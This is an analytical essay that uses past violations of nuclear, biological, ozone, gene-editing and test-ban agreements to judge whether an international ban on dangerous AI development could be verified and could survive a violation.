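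Iraq's secret factory at Tarmiya was easy to see. Its substation could supply 175 MW, more than a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need. During the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Then a plane diverted from another mission bombed its largest building, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. A defector later explained what the equipment was for. That July, Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

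Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. But after ten years of secret work, Iraq had only eight of the planned 70 separators running in Tarmiya's main hall. By Iraq's account, the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, whereas the goal was more than 90 per cent.

Other programmes went unnoticed for years. The United States discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly committed to the project, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s. Western intelligence agencies broke it up only after October 2003, when they arranged to stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had also received a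 bomb design but still had no working enrichment plant.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats the Khan network and Iran's covert work as evidence that inspectors need to do more than visit declared sites. Governments had begun to act on this after Iraq, and from the late 1990s many countries accepted Additional Protocols, which let inspectors investigate suspicious undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure of this system but calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. Inspectors still depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn where to look.

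No country is known to have tried to divert enough nuclear material for a bomb from a site under full inspection, and would-be violators turned to other sites instead. Scher thinks covert AI research would be even harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate it, and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme's tens of thousands of employees worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

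In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention within a year, but it had no conclusive evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

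Members that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but suspicion alone achieved little because the Soviet Union had a veto there. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They report that countries have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block an inspection.

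Biological weapons are hard to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. In *Proving the Negative*, a *War on the Rocks* article, Daley (2026) contrasts this with missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise. He places AI data centres in between because they are large and fixed but can do permitted and forbidden work on the same machines. Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed for political reasons, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls.

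As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war. The treaty survived and now has more than 180 members, though enforcement had little to do with that. If possessing the weapons had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have happened long before anyone could prove the violation.

### A gas that shows up in the air

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make foam insulation, destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to end production by 2010, with minor exemptions. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Countries were still officially reporting production close to zero.

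Scientists could detect the violation without entering the country responsible, because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere and they had measured its concentration for decades. Another team used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. China's government then cracked down. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the increase.

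The illegal gas will remain in the atmosphere for decades, so nobody could fully undo the violation. But each tonne added to the damage, so stopping production after six or seven years prevented most of the further damage. AI training doesn't release a gas that could reveal a violation.

### One scientist against a norm

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, created such babies anyway by disabling the CCR5 gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018 and a third child in 2019.

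He Jiankui began recruiting couples for his gene-editing trial in 2017, and the public learned of it in November 2018, when MIT Technology Review found documents describing it. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had alerted the public. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that whistleblowers will help enforce an AI ban, since these scientists lived in open societies and faced no threat from He.

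A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to repeat the experiment, but he is not known to have done so. Nobody has confirmed the birth of another edited child since the third from He Jiankui's experiment, although several American start-ups were openly working towards embryo editing by 2025.

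He Jiankui's success in creating gene-edited babies made it no easier to hide a second attempt, and it gave him no power over other scientists. The three children may pass on their altered genes, but three people hardly affect the human population. Prison and disgrace could therefore still deter others after he broke the norm.

### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

Governments sometimes avoid the problem of secret violations by leaving the activity that is hardest to monitor out of a ban. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban would require inspections of suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

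Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Inspections could reveal cheating, but they could also be a cover for spying. Some experts had suggested that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents treated this as proof that nobody could verify the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the muffling would be.

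Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose which to investigate at random. If only one is a secret test, three inspections have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 27 and 53 per cent. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but a few inspections are still much more useful against a long series of violations than against a single one.

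The negotiators did not agree on a number. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The superpowers then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. China, which had not signed, tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, so banning only what governments could verify had value.

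An AI agreement could leave out small clusters or research for the same reason. That would be a reasonable compromise for slowing development, but a ban meant to stop every successor would leave open the routes that are hardest to watch. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He expects a similar dispute over what counts as adequate proof. A government that fears spying will restrict access, and its rivals, left uncertain, will have reason to demand more access. Even this agreement depends on finding runs quickly, because inspectors who discover a run after someone has copied the model are too late to give a warning.

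Better instruments eventually made underground tests easier to detect. But an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for a complete test ban, and Daley doubts that AI negotiators will have that long.

### Why these bans could survive a violation

The table compares the main violation of each ban. Its second column gives only a rough idea of who could have done the same.

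| Ban | Who could have broken it | How long the violation went unseen | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (Iraq) | Perhaps 30 countries with the technical capacity | About 10 years | War and inspections ended the programme |
| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | Most countries with a vaccine industry | 4 years until the Sverdlovsk leak, 14 until a defector confirmed it | Russia admitted the programme and ordered it to end |
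| CFC-11 (factories in China) | Chemical manufacturers in many countries | About 6 years | Emissions fell within about a year |
| Heritable gene editing (He) | Many laboratories working with a fertility clinic | Less than 2 years | Prison for He and stricter laws |

In the last three cases, the violation began within about three years of the ban or norm, so "someone will try" is a safe assumption. None of these cases fits the pessimists' other assumption, that one success is enough and nobody can undo it. Each further violation would have done more harm, so enforcers still had reason to stop the next one. Writers on AI disagree about whether the first dangerous successor would be different. The older bans are a reasonable comparison for an ordinary successor, which others could withstand.

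Governments also learned from the violations they survived. Nuclear inspectors gained stronger powers because Iraq had deceived them, and China tightened its criminal law because of He Jiankui. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. If the first successful violation of a ban would be final, the ban would need verification that strong from the beginning.

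Nuclear history gives a rough idea of how long such a ban might last. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons (South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea), or about one every 14 years. At that constant rate, a ban that fails after one success has a 49 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 24 per cent chance of lasting 20. But only North Korea has acquired them since 1990, and at a rate of one success every 36 years, the chances rise to 76 and 57 per cent.

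None of the four was a member of the treaty when it acquired its weapons, so these figures measure how far the technology spread but are weak evidence of how well the treaty bound its members. They would suit a ban that AI builders could choose not to join, but might be too pessimistic for one that controlled every chip supplier. Faster progress in algorithms would make them too optimistic.

### Violations missing from the record

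All these figures come from violations that became known. A war exposed Iraq's programme and a defector confirmed the Soviet one. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them. Foreign governments had long suspected the programme, but they might never have learned the details if South Africa had kept quiet.

Undiscovered violations also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose that enforcers have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a violation each year, so that discovery takes ten years on average. After 20 years, they will have found 88 per cent of the violations that began at the start, after about seven years on average. A history written then will omit the other 12 per cent.

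Choosing well-known violations creates the opposite bias, because bans that people obey attract less attention. For example, many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone, although scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. A fair base rate would include such cases, but it is hard to tell how many people would have tried without a ban.

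The record also can't contain a violation that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. The survival of these four bans is therefore good evidence about survivable violations, but almost no evidence about how often a ban would prevent one that would kill everyone.
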